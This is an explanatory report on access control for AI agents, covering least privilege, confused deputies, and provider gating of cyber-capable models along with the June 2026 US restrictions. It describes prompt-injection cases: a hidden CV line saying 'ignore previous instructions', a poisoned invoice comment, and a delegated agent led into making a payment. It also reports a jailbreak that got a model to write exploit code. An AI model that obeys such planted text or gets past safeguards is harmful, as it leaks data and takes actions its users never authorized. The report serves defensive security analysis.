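# Access control for AI systems and the limits on what AI agents may reach

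## What is access control, and why are AI agents hard to fit into it?

Access control is the part of computer security that decides who may use a system, what they may do with it and which data they may reach. Operating systems, databases and company file stores all have some form of it. Its designers worked out the main ideas in the 1960s and 1970s, when many people first had to share one computer, and they had human users and ordinary programs in mind. An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools, and it behaves like neither a human user nor an ordinary program. Companies now give agents access to the same files, mailboxes and payment services their employees use.

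A principal is a person, agent or service that a system can identify and give permissions to. A resource is anything the system controls access to, such as a file, a database table or a mailbox. A permission is a rule that allows one kind of operation on one set of resources, for example reading invoices. Authentication establishes which principal is making a request, typically with a password or another credential. Authorization decides whether that principal may do what it requests. NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, a handbook from the US standards agency, distinguishes the two. With agents, the trouble comes from requests that are authenticated but should not be carried out. A mail service, for example, can be certain which account is sending a message without being able to tell from that whether the message should go out.

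Suppose a finance employee asks an AI agent to find all invoices more than 60 days overdue and email a summary to one named auditor. Her account can read 12,000 invoices and 50,000 shared files, and it can email anyone. The task requires only 40 of the invoices, none of the shared files and one recipient. If the agent works under her account, it can read 300 times as many invoices as the task requires and send what it finds to any email address.

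None of the employee's permissions looks alarming on its own, but she can do more by combining them. With permission to read invoices and permission to send mail, she can send every invoice to a competitor. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore separates permissions from authority, which is everything a principal can actually reach and bring about with its permissions. The company tolerates this risk in an employee because it also relies on her judgement, her contract and the law. When she sets an agent to work, she makes a grant, handing over part of her authority for a task, with conditions. An approval is a person's explicit consent to one sensitive action or to a wider grant.

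### The access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave the field its standard picture, a table with a row for each principal and a column for each resource. Each cell holds the operations that the principal may perform on the resource. For three principals at the finance employee's company it might look like this:

| | Invoices | Shared files | Outgoing email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance employee | read | read | send |
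| Warehouse manager | none | read, write | send |
| Accounting program | read, write | none | none |

A real matrix would have a column for every file and would be almost empty, so systems store it in pieces. They can store it by column, giving each object an access-control list. The invoice store's list has two entries, the finance employee and the accounting program, and the store refuses everyone else. Systems can also store the matrix by row, as capabilities that the principals hold. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to the object it names.

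Lampson's matrix also came with rules for changing its entries. One rule gave each permission a "copy flag" that determined whether the holder could pass it on. Lampson wanted the flag to stop an untested program from giving away its owner's access, so the worry about what a program might do with borrowed authority is about as old as the matrix.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access-control lists and capabilities differ in how programs refer to things, although a static table of permissions can make them look equivalent. Under an access-control list, a program asks for a file by name, and the system separately checks whether the program's account is on the list. With the kind of capability the paper defends, the reference and the right are one object, so a program cannot even refer to a file it may not use. The paper also notes that lists need stable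 names. In practice those names are user accounts, and every program a user starts gets the user's whole row of the table. Miller, Yee and Shapiro knew of no list-based system in which each running program had its own row. The invoice agent likewise gets the finance employee's whole row, though its job needs only a small part of it.

Keeping lists for individual people is laborious, and most large organisations have moved to roles. In role-based access control, which David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalized in 1992, an administrator gives permissions to roles such as "accounts clerk" and then assigns people to the roles. According to NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, most users in enterprises of 500 or more people worked under such a system by 2010. Attribute-based access control instead evaluates a rule against facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances. In NIST's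 example, all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the medical records of heart patients. The same rule covers any new nurse who has those attributes. Rules can also take in the time of day or the requester's location. Roles handle such conditions badly because an administrator has to create a role for every combination, a problem practitioners call "role explosion".

An administrator could write an attribute rule that lets this agent read invoices more than 60 days past due and send mail to one address. But someone would have to write that rule for a request the employee typed ten seconds ago. Meanwhile, standing permissions tend to grow. NIST observes that users accumulate privileges when owners fail to remove them from access lists, which is one way an account can end up with access to 50,000 files.

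### Two principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder list eight design principles for protection, and two of them appear in nearly everything researchers now propose for agents. One is the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should work "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage an accident or error can cause. It also gives investigators fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

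Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder meant this to cover start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. A third principle, fail-safe defaults, denies access unless a rule permits it. A user soon complains if an administrator forgets to permit something, but a failure to forbid something may go unnoticed.

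They offered these as warnings rather than absolute rules. Still, the first two depend on each other. Suppose the invoice store checks every read, but the agent works under the employee's account. All 12,000 reads pass, and the checks protect nothing because the account's permissions are far too broad.

### The confused deputy

A program can also do damage without exceeding its permissions. The standard example is a "nearly true story" in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file called STAT in the directory SYSX, so Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write in that directory. The billing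 records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy then considers the obvious fixes and finds that none of them works. The compiler could refuse to write in other directories, but customers had good reasons to want output there. It could refuse to write in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and somebody with proper access to SYSX might want output in it. It could refuse to write to BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and the programmers would have to change the compiler whenever another one appeared. The code had been correct until somebody added the licence.

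He traces the problem to the compiler, which "serves two masters". It had some authority from the customer and some from its licence, and it could not indicate which it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a command that let a program "switch hats" between them, but some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the rule for opening a file grew to contain fourteen "ands" and "ors". Capabilities solve the problem. The compiler holds a capability for STAT and nothing else in SYSX, and the customer supplies a capability for the file that will receive the debugging output. A customer with no right to BILL has no capability for it, and so cannot have the compiler write there.

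Miller and colleagues call the underlying condition ambient authority, meaning authority that a program uses without choosing it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens if the person in front of it is worthy, so nobody can reserve a key for one purpose. They claim only that removing ambient authority makes it possible to write a deputy that nobody can confuse. A program that tries every key it has until one fits is still as easy to fool as Hardy's compiler.

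### How an agent works, and what prompt injection is

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools repeatedly in a loop. In the invoice case, the loop starts when the employee's request goes into the model's context (the text the model works from), alongside descriptions of the available tools. Many agents find and call these tools through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a widely used standard. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request to run a function, here perhaps a search for unpaid invoices by due date. Ordinary software around the model, rather than the model itself, runs the search and adds the results to the context. To run it, the software presents an access token, a digital credential that the invoice service checks before carrying out the request. The model uses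 the longer context to produce the next call, to open an invoice or look up the auditor's address. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another call.

So the employee's instruction, the tool descriptions and the contents of the invoices all end up in one stream of text, and outsiders may have written some of it. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. The Record reports a simple example from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A comment field in an overdue invoice could hold a similar line saying that the auditor also needs all other invoices sent to a second address.

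When a model could only write, the worst result of such a trick was bad text. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) points out that the same trick produces wrong actions when the model has tools, and that broad or long-lived permissions make those actions worse.

Older software had a comparable weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects a name or an address. Engineers learned to send commands and data to the database separately, which defeats the attack. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* warns against expecting the same fix for prompt injection, because a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes NCSC's view that prompt injection may never be eliminated as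 completely as SQL injection can be. NCSC suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

The comparison with Hardy's compiler is a good one, although the NCSC adds in its warning that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models. The NCSC is right that capabilities cannot stop a model from mistaking an invoice comment for an order, but it underestimates how much they can limit the damage. If the agent holds capabilities for only 40 invoices and one recipient, the mistaken model still cannot reach the other 11,960 invoices or write to a second address.

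Writers on agents also use "confused deputy" for two different situations. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines an agent as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for which (user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R, where R is the set of permitted pairs of principal and resource. In the paper's example, an employee who cannot read the personnel database gets everybody's salary by asking an assistant that can. This definition does not cover the poisoned invoice, which *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes better with "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The finance employee may read all 12,000 invoices herself, so a check that compared the agent's permissions with hers would find nothing wrong while the agent mailed them to a stranger. The person without authority in that case is whoever wrote the comment, and he never logs in.

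The confusion is even harder to spot when several agents are involved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user authorizes a coordinating agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a side effect, such as a payment. The coordinating agent passes the job to a second agent, which handles finance, but leaves out the condition that the work was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and carries out the request. Passing part of one's authority to another principal is called delegation. The delegation here lacks attenuation, the narrowing of authority at each handover so that it can never grow. The payment tool authenticates its caller correctly but cannot detect that a stranger's message triggered the request.

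### Why agents strain the model

Access control depends heavily on a program having a fixed job, as Christodorescu and colleagues show with Android phone apps. The developer knows what the app does and picks its permissions from a list, the user sees them at installation, and an analyst can inspect the code to find out whether the app needs them. For an agent, the only description of the job is a request in plain language. Their example is a browser agent asked to comment that the job is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work. The right policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request, and if she next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different one. Wiping the agent's context before setting the new policy would be safe, but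 the agent would lose everything it has found out so far. Keeping the context means working out the new policy in the presence of text that may contain an attack.

The invoice task has a milder form of this problem. It needs only 40 invoices, but a person or program has to search all 12,000 to find them. There may also be several ways to do the job. Zhou and Zhang imagine an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can either process them locally or retrieve a broader set and send it to a hosted analysis service. If both reports are good enough, granting exactly the permissions the second plan needs would look like least privilege but would allow more access than the task requires.

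Agents are also of little use unless what they read can affect what they do. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that is about to send a report. A trusted directory identifies Alice as the contact the user meant, and a retrieved document contains a request to copy in Bob as well. Both texts are relevant to the task and would change the agent's next tool call, but the directory only settles a choice the user had already permitted, whereas the document would add a recipient. Christodorescu and colleagues make a similar point about GitLab, where they approve of an agent that finds that the issue it is summarizing depends on another and summarizes both. They distinguish useful adjustment from prompt injection by where the text came from and how large a change it causes.

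Conventional access control has no place to record either of these. It checks only whether this principal may perform this operation, and the finance employee's account passes that check for both Alice and Bob. Information-flow control is an attempt to fill this gap by attaching labels to data and enforcing rules about where it may go. Forcing outside sources to give short, harmless-looking answers does not help much either. Zhou and Zhang point out that a bare "yes" to "Is this draft ready for external release?" can lead to confidential data leaving the company.

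Christodorescu and colleagues think the model itself is a weak foundation for access control, even though it can read text and judge it. A guard that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests would be excellent against accidents, but an attacker can search for inputs in the 1% it misses.

The last difficulty is that an authorization check applies only to the moment it runs, while an agent's actions can take effect much later. The finance employee may withdraw her consent while the email is waiting in a queue, or the company may replace the auditor. Saltzer and Schroeder described a small version of this problem in 1975. When an owner revokes access to a file that somebody is using, letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting him off may wreck his work. Zhou and Zhang explain that the effect of revoking an agent's access depends on how far the task has progressed. Revocation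 blocks future reads of the invoices, but it does not remove the figures already in the agent's context, cancel a request that another service has accepted, or recall a message from the auditor's inbox.

Checks on single actions can also miss a limit that applies to the whole task. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is authorized to buy one item and delegates the purchase to two other agents, permitting each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. Retries carry a similar risk, because after a timeout the agent cannot tell whether the original order went through. Payment systems have long handled this by using the same identifier for every attempt, so that the service can recognize a duplicate. This works when the second attempt is a copy of the first, but an agent may make a new plan after a timeout, with different arguments or a different tool.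 If the email to the auditor seems to have failed, the invoice agent might put the summary in a shared folder and send her a link, and by then the email may have arrived as well.

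## Who may use a powerful AI model, and who decides?

Running an AI agent requires access to the model behind it. The companies that build the strongest models mostly host them, which means they keep the models on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Hosting lets the provider check every request, see which account sent it, and refuse that account a particular model or a particular kind of help.

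### Accounts, identity checks and tiers

A person signs in to an account with a password or a stronger method, while a program usually sends an API key, a string of characters, with each request. Both credentials identify the account but provide little information about the person or company behind it, so providers have begun to check identity before they unlock sensitive capabilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its procedure in *Identity verification on Claude*. An individual shows a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Somebody applying for an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number.

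The provider then has to decide what a verified customer may do. It can reserve a model for approved customers, or it can give everyone the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted customers, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, they are the same underlying model. They differ in their safeguards, mainly in the classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor an exchange and block requests or answers that look dangerous.

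Using a classifier is harder than checking an access-control list, because a classifier has to judge what a piece of text is for. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". The loss seems small for most users. On a test of scientific research by agents, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervene. People who test computer systems for a living will encounter the safeguards far more often.

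Providers also consider the country an organisation works in. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists reasons for turning an organisation away, including its legal environment, the risk that somebody diverts the capability, and the risk that a government compels the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

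### Mythos and Trusted Access for Cyber

Both companies built their tiers around cyber security first. The work is dual use: the same skills serve defence and attack. An engineer may need code that exploits a flaw to prove that a patch works, and an attacker needs the same code to break in. The two requests can be worded identically, so the provider treats the person's identity as evidence of their purpose.

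In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that look after critical software access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the initial number of organisations at about 40 and reported that Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release. The partners included Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*, and several large banks reportedly got access to test the model after US officials urged it. In early June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, which brought the total to about 200 according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

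OpenAI let in more people and set their level of access by how thoroughly they had been vetted. Its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, took applications from individuals as well as organisations. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Approved defenders got the same model with fewer refusals when they analysed malware, sorted vulnerabilities by urgency or checked patches. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

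### The June 2026 restrictions

Until June the two companies had largely made these decisions themselves. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government sent it an export control directive. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official confirming that the directive came from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included the company's foreign employees.

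Anthropic cut off everybody because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. The government had in effect written an attribute rule, like the one NIST describes for nurses and heart patients, but based it on an attribute that the system did not hold. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, Anthropic had to refuse anyone whose nationality it could not check, including Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls to check users' nationality.

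The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could do the same. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence.

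Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had "shared" the participants with the government. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) uses the stronger word "approved" and puts their number at roughly 20.

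OpenAI said in the announcement that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It was accepting the limits for a few weeks because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

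On the same day, the government let more than 100 US companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again. It did not reveal how it would vet them, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). For a few days, these organisations could use Mythos 5, but nobody could use Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence. 9to5Mac reports that the company had promised to find and address security risks in the models, agree with officials on how it would release later models, and tell them of any malicious activity it found. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it flags more harmless requests during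 ordinary coding. Christodorescu and colleagues' warning about guards that catch 99% of attacks applies here, since an attacker can keep trying other techniques. Anthropic also thinks that nobody can make a model completely immune to jailbreaks.

OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and citing an executive order of 2 June that rules out any mandatory federal licence for releasing a model. The official added that any testing was voluntary.

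The official has a point about OpenAI, which had received a request. But Anthropic had received a binding order under export-control law ten days after the President signed that executive order. OpenAI had seen the government take its main rival's best models off the market, which gave it a strong reason to agree to any voluntary request.

### Where access stood in December 2026

Over the following months, both companies widened access. Anthropic began by giving customers the model's results but not direct use of the model. In August, it started running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers who receive only these results cannot ask the model for an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a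 user can steer the model directly.

In October Anthropic divided direct access into three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. OpenAI renamed its program Daybreak Trusted Access and now has two tiers above the standard one, which OpenAI calls Blue and Red. In early December the tiers were as follows:

| Tier | Who can apply | Main work it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | individuals and organisations | incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real |
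| Anthropic Red Team Access | organisations, up to 75 users | authorized penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | organisations, up to 25 users | authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | individuals and organisations | sorting vulnerabilities, malware analysis, checking patches |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | organisations | advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research, specialised cyber models |

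All three Anthropic tiers include Mythos 5.2. An independent researcher with a paid subscription can therefore apply for a model of the class that Anthropic reserved for about 40 organisations in April, and the company aims to answer within two days. The tier determines how far Anthropic relaxes the safeguards. Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Approval for cyber work leaves the biology safeguards in place, and life scientists apply through a separate program.

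Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity and describe their security work. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own testers must name the team and its lead, document its security program with a certificate or something similar, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show that the testers are competent, for example with professional certifications or published research. A specialist testing firm can qualify with a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued vulnerability. Small firms without such a credential need a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

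Customers need the higher tier, Red, to get fewer refusals on OpenAI's newest models. A Blue customer gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, which refuses less only for Red customers. GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Red. Approval takes effect only after an administrator has enabled it and the user has switched Daybreak on for the request. This applies least privilege well, because an approved engineer can do ordinary work under standard safeguards and switch Daybreak on only when she needs more, much as Tymshare's programs had to switch between sets of permissions.

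Several parties decide who may use a model. The provider approves the organisation, US officials help review applications for Anthropic's most permissive tier, and the organisation's administrator chooses which colleagues get access.

### Is gating worth it?

Anthropic's main argument for gating is that defenders who get a powerful model early can find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026) offers some evidence that defenders used this time. It reports that the Glasswing program had identified more than 10,000 high-severity vulnerabilities in its partners' code by early June. But that is the number of flaws found, and attackers can use a flaw until someone fixes it.

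The head start was also short. By 26 June, less than three months after Glasswing began, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. Two weeks later anyone could use Sol, with safeguards. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reports that a Chinese model had matched a top US model on important cyber security benchmarks by the time the export controls ended.

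The June restrictions drew sharper criticism than the tiers had. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works at the AI security company Corridor, organised *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026). Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos told reporters that almost nobody in the industry believed the action had "any factual basis". He had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones.

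Anthropic's own tests support his view. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Stamos and his fellow signatories reached the same conclusion, and the government published no evidence against it. Based on what is publicly known, the order withdrew a capability that any attacker could have found elsewhere.

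Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging such findings and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon finding would have scored very low on the first criterion. If officials and companies had agreed on such a scale beforehand, they could have argued in June about how the finding scored.

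The signatories also thought that the order harmed the people it was supposed to protect. Defenders need to know whether code is insecure, and the Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify insecure code. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". He said elsewhere that this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" if the administration wanted to beat China. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that attackers ignore policies that defenders have to follow.

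The strength of this argument depends on how much more capable the restricted model is than whatever an attacker can get without permission. In June the gap was close to zero for the ability in dispute. In April it was probably large for the full abilities of Mythos Preview, so a few months of restricted access look like a reasonable trade-off in that case. The letter does not really contest this. Its signatories asked the government to lift its order on both models, but they did not ask Anthropic to open Mythos to everyone.

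Critics also complained that officials were handing out favours. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) to "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out", company by company and without a law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". An early place on the list is very valuable to a bank or a software company, and a company left off cannot appeal against criteria it has never seen.

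The critics all objected to how officials had made this particular decision, but few wanted the government to have no say. Trahan co-authored a bill to regulate AI. Anthropic said in the statement announcing the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. The open letter's signatories disagreed about regulation, but they asked that any rules be based on scientific evaluation and made through a democratic process.

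TechRadar reported that users have worried about privacy since Anthropic announced its identity checks in April. Anthropic says that an outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can look at the records when needed, such as to review an appeal, but does not copy the images or train models on them. It will disclose the data if a valid legal process requires it.

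For professionals, the conversations may be more sensitive than the passport. Prompts and answers from Mythos models are kept for 30 days by default, and the verification program requires by default that Anthropic staff be able to review automated safety flags. A penetration tester's prompts may well describe unpatched vulnerabilities in a client's network, which would make the retained data valuable to an attacker. Some customers have exemptions, and Anthropic plans a system that would keep the data in the customer's own infrastructure while automated monitoring continues.

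### What gating cannot reach

These controls all depend on the provider receiving the request. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Such a user has no account for the developer to check or suspend, and can remove any classifier that comes with the model. The developer cannot take back downloaded copies. The open letter's signatories thought Chinese open-weight models were "only months behind" the best American ones. If they are right, gating can delay an ability's spread by months, and an extra identity check at Anthropic or OpenAI does not lengthen that delay.

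Stolen accounts also defeat gating, because a thief with an approved engineer's credentials gets her tier of access. Both companies have therefore tightened login as well as vetting. In June, OpenAI began requiring individuals who use its most permissive models to have a phishing-resistant login, which works only on the genuine site, so a user cannot be tricked into entering it on a fake one. Anthropic will require the same for Defense Access from 15 December 2026. Until then, API keys for that tier expire within seven days. After that, Anthropic will stop allowing them, and programs will have to prove their identity with short-lived credentials instead. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list, so a key copied to another network should fail.

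These measures shorten the time a stolen credential is useful. They offer less protection against a thief who controls the engineer's computer, because the thief's requests come from the right machine on the right network. Anthropic also relies on organisations to attest that they have the required controls, and the reliability of each attestation depends on the organisation that signs it.

An approved customer can also share its access with others. It could run a program that forwards strangers' requests under its own account and returns the answers. The provider would see only a properly authenticated customer, so checking that customer's identity again would not reveal the forwarding. This resembles the confused deputy problem, except that the customer misuses its access knowingly. OpenAI forbids resale and forwarding, and bars customers from building Daybreak into products for outsiders.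 Anthropic requires separate approval before a customer uses the model to serve its own clients, and does not yet accept applications for products in which those clients could prompt the model.

A provider can enforce a ban only if it can detect violations, which requires looking at behaviour across many requests. OpenAI reviews flagged accounts over whole series of conversations, partly to distinguish persistent attackers from researchers who use the same technical vocabulary. Anthropic says it keeps data partly to detect bad actors. A provider that agrees to store no data for a customer therefore loses much of its ability to detect reselling.

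## How can a company assistant show each employee only what that employee may see?

Companies usually want an AI assistant to answer questions from their own documents. A warehouse manager should be able to ask about the travel policy but not learn anything about a colleague's pay. The company has already set most of the necessary permissions in its file store. But the assistant often works from a copy of the documents or a model trained on them, and neither automatically keeps those permissions.

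### Retrieval with permissions

Most company assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the model's context together with the question. Beforehand, an indexing program cuts each document into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages about similar subjects get similar vectors. When an employee asks a question, the software converts it into a vector too and finds the passages with the nearest vectors.

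None of these steps involves permissions. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), early releases of several vector databases did not even have authentication. The vectors themselves also need protection. Researchers showed in 2023 that they could turn a vector back into most of its text, so anyone who can read the database can recover most of the text in the documents.

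Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how Microsoft engineers added permissions to AI search for a customer with many sensitive files in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents. Their indexing program reads each file together with its access-control list. Because a SharePoint file can inherit permissions from the folder or site above it, the program works out the final list for every file. It stores the permitted users and groups next to the text, and identifies people by their fixed identifiers in the company's login system because names and email addresses change. The program can read only the sites that an administrator has named, whereas a common shortcut is to give such programs access to every site in the organisation.

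When an employee asks a question, the assistant sends the search service a token that identifies her. Microsoft's Azure AI Search reads her identifier from the token, looks up her groups and returns only documents whose access lists include her or one of her groups. It also checks that the assistant itself may search the index. If it cannot look up her groups, it returns an error and no results. The model receives only passages from documents she may see, so this protection does not depend on the model's judgement.

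However, two preview versions of the service from 2025 returned all documents if an authorized application sent no user token, so a developer who forgot the token could have shown every document to every user. Since November 2025, a request without a token returns only public documents. The service also supports up to 1,000 permission entries for a SharePoint file, and Microsoft warns that it might not enforce any entries beyond that.

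### Filtering before and after ranking

Suppose the assistant retrieves the ten passages that best match the warehouse manager's question, but eight come from files he isn't allowed to read. If the software filters after ranking, it discards those eight and gives the model only two passages, even though there might be others he is allowed to read ranked below the top ten. If it filters before ranking, it searches only the files he is allowed to read and gives the model the ten best matches from those.

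A search that filters its results afterwards can compensate by fetching more of them. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, calculate how much more with an inflation factor, λ = ⌈N / Nᵣ⌉, where N is the number of vectors in the index and Nᵣ is the number that the role r may read. If the manager's role may read a fifth of the index, λ is 5, and the search has to fetch 50 results to get about ten that the manager may read. The search also keeps a queue of candidates, typically five to ten times as long as the list of results, so the queue grows from 50–100 entries to 250–500.

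The factor λ is an average over the whole index, but restricted files tend to cluster by subject. A role that may read 90% of the files has a λ of 2, so the search would fetch 20 results. If the question is about salaries, all 20 might still be restricted files from the personnel department.

A separate index for each role avoids the problem but stores a shared document once for every role that may read it. In Han and colleagues' small example with three roles, this takes 1.5 times the space of a single index. *HONEYBEE* (2025) seeks a compromise between separate indexes and a single index by dividing the collection into partitions within a storage limit. Han and colleagues group documents by the exact set of roles that may read them, copy some groups where this speeds up searches, and merge others once they reach their storage limit. Their main method was 8.7 to 42.6 times faster than HONEYBEE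 in tests where each query came from one role. They acknowledge that searching a single index and filtering the results afterwards is more efficient for somebody who may read most of the collection.

The Microsoft engineers have a different reason for warning against filtering after retrieval. By then, the forbidden text has already reached the application. This is a good objection when the application does the filtering, but a weaker one when the search service discards forbidden results internally. In that case, the main drawbacks are slower searches and missing passages.

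### Stale permissions, caches and shared memory

A copied access-control list goes out of date when the original permissions change. If the company removes the manager's access to a file on Monday morning and the indexing program next runs on Monday night, the assistant can still show him the file until then. According to Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025), connectors that bring outside data into its Copilot assistant used to update permissions about once a day by default and can now do so more often. A company can also have permission changes trigger new indexing. The engineers' customer chose a regular schedule and accepted the delay.

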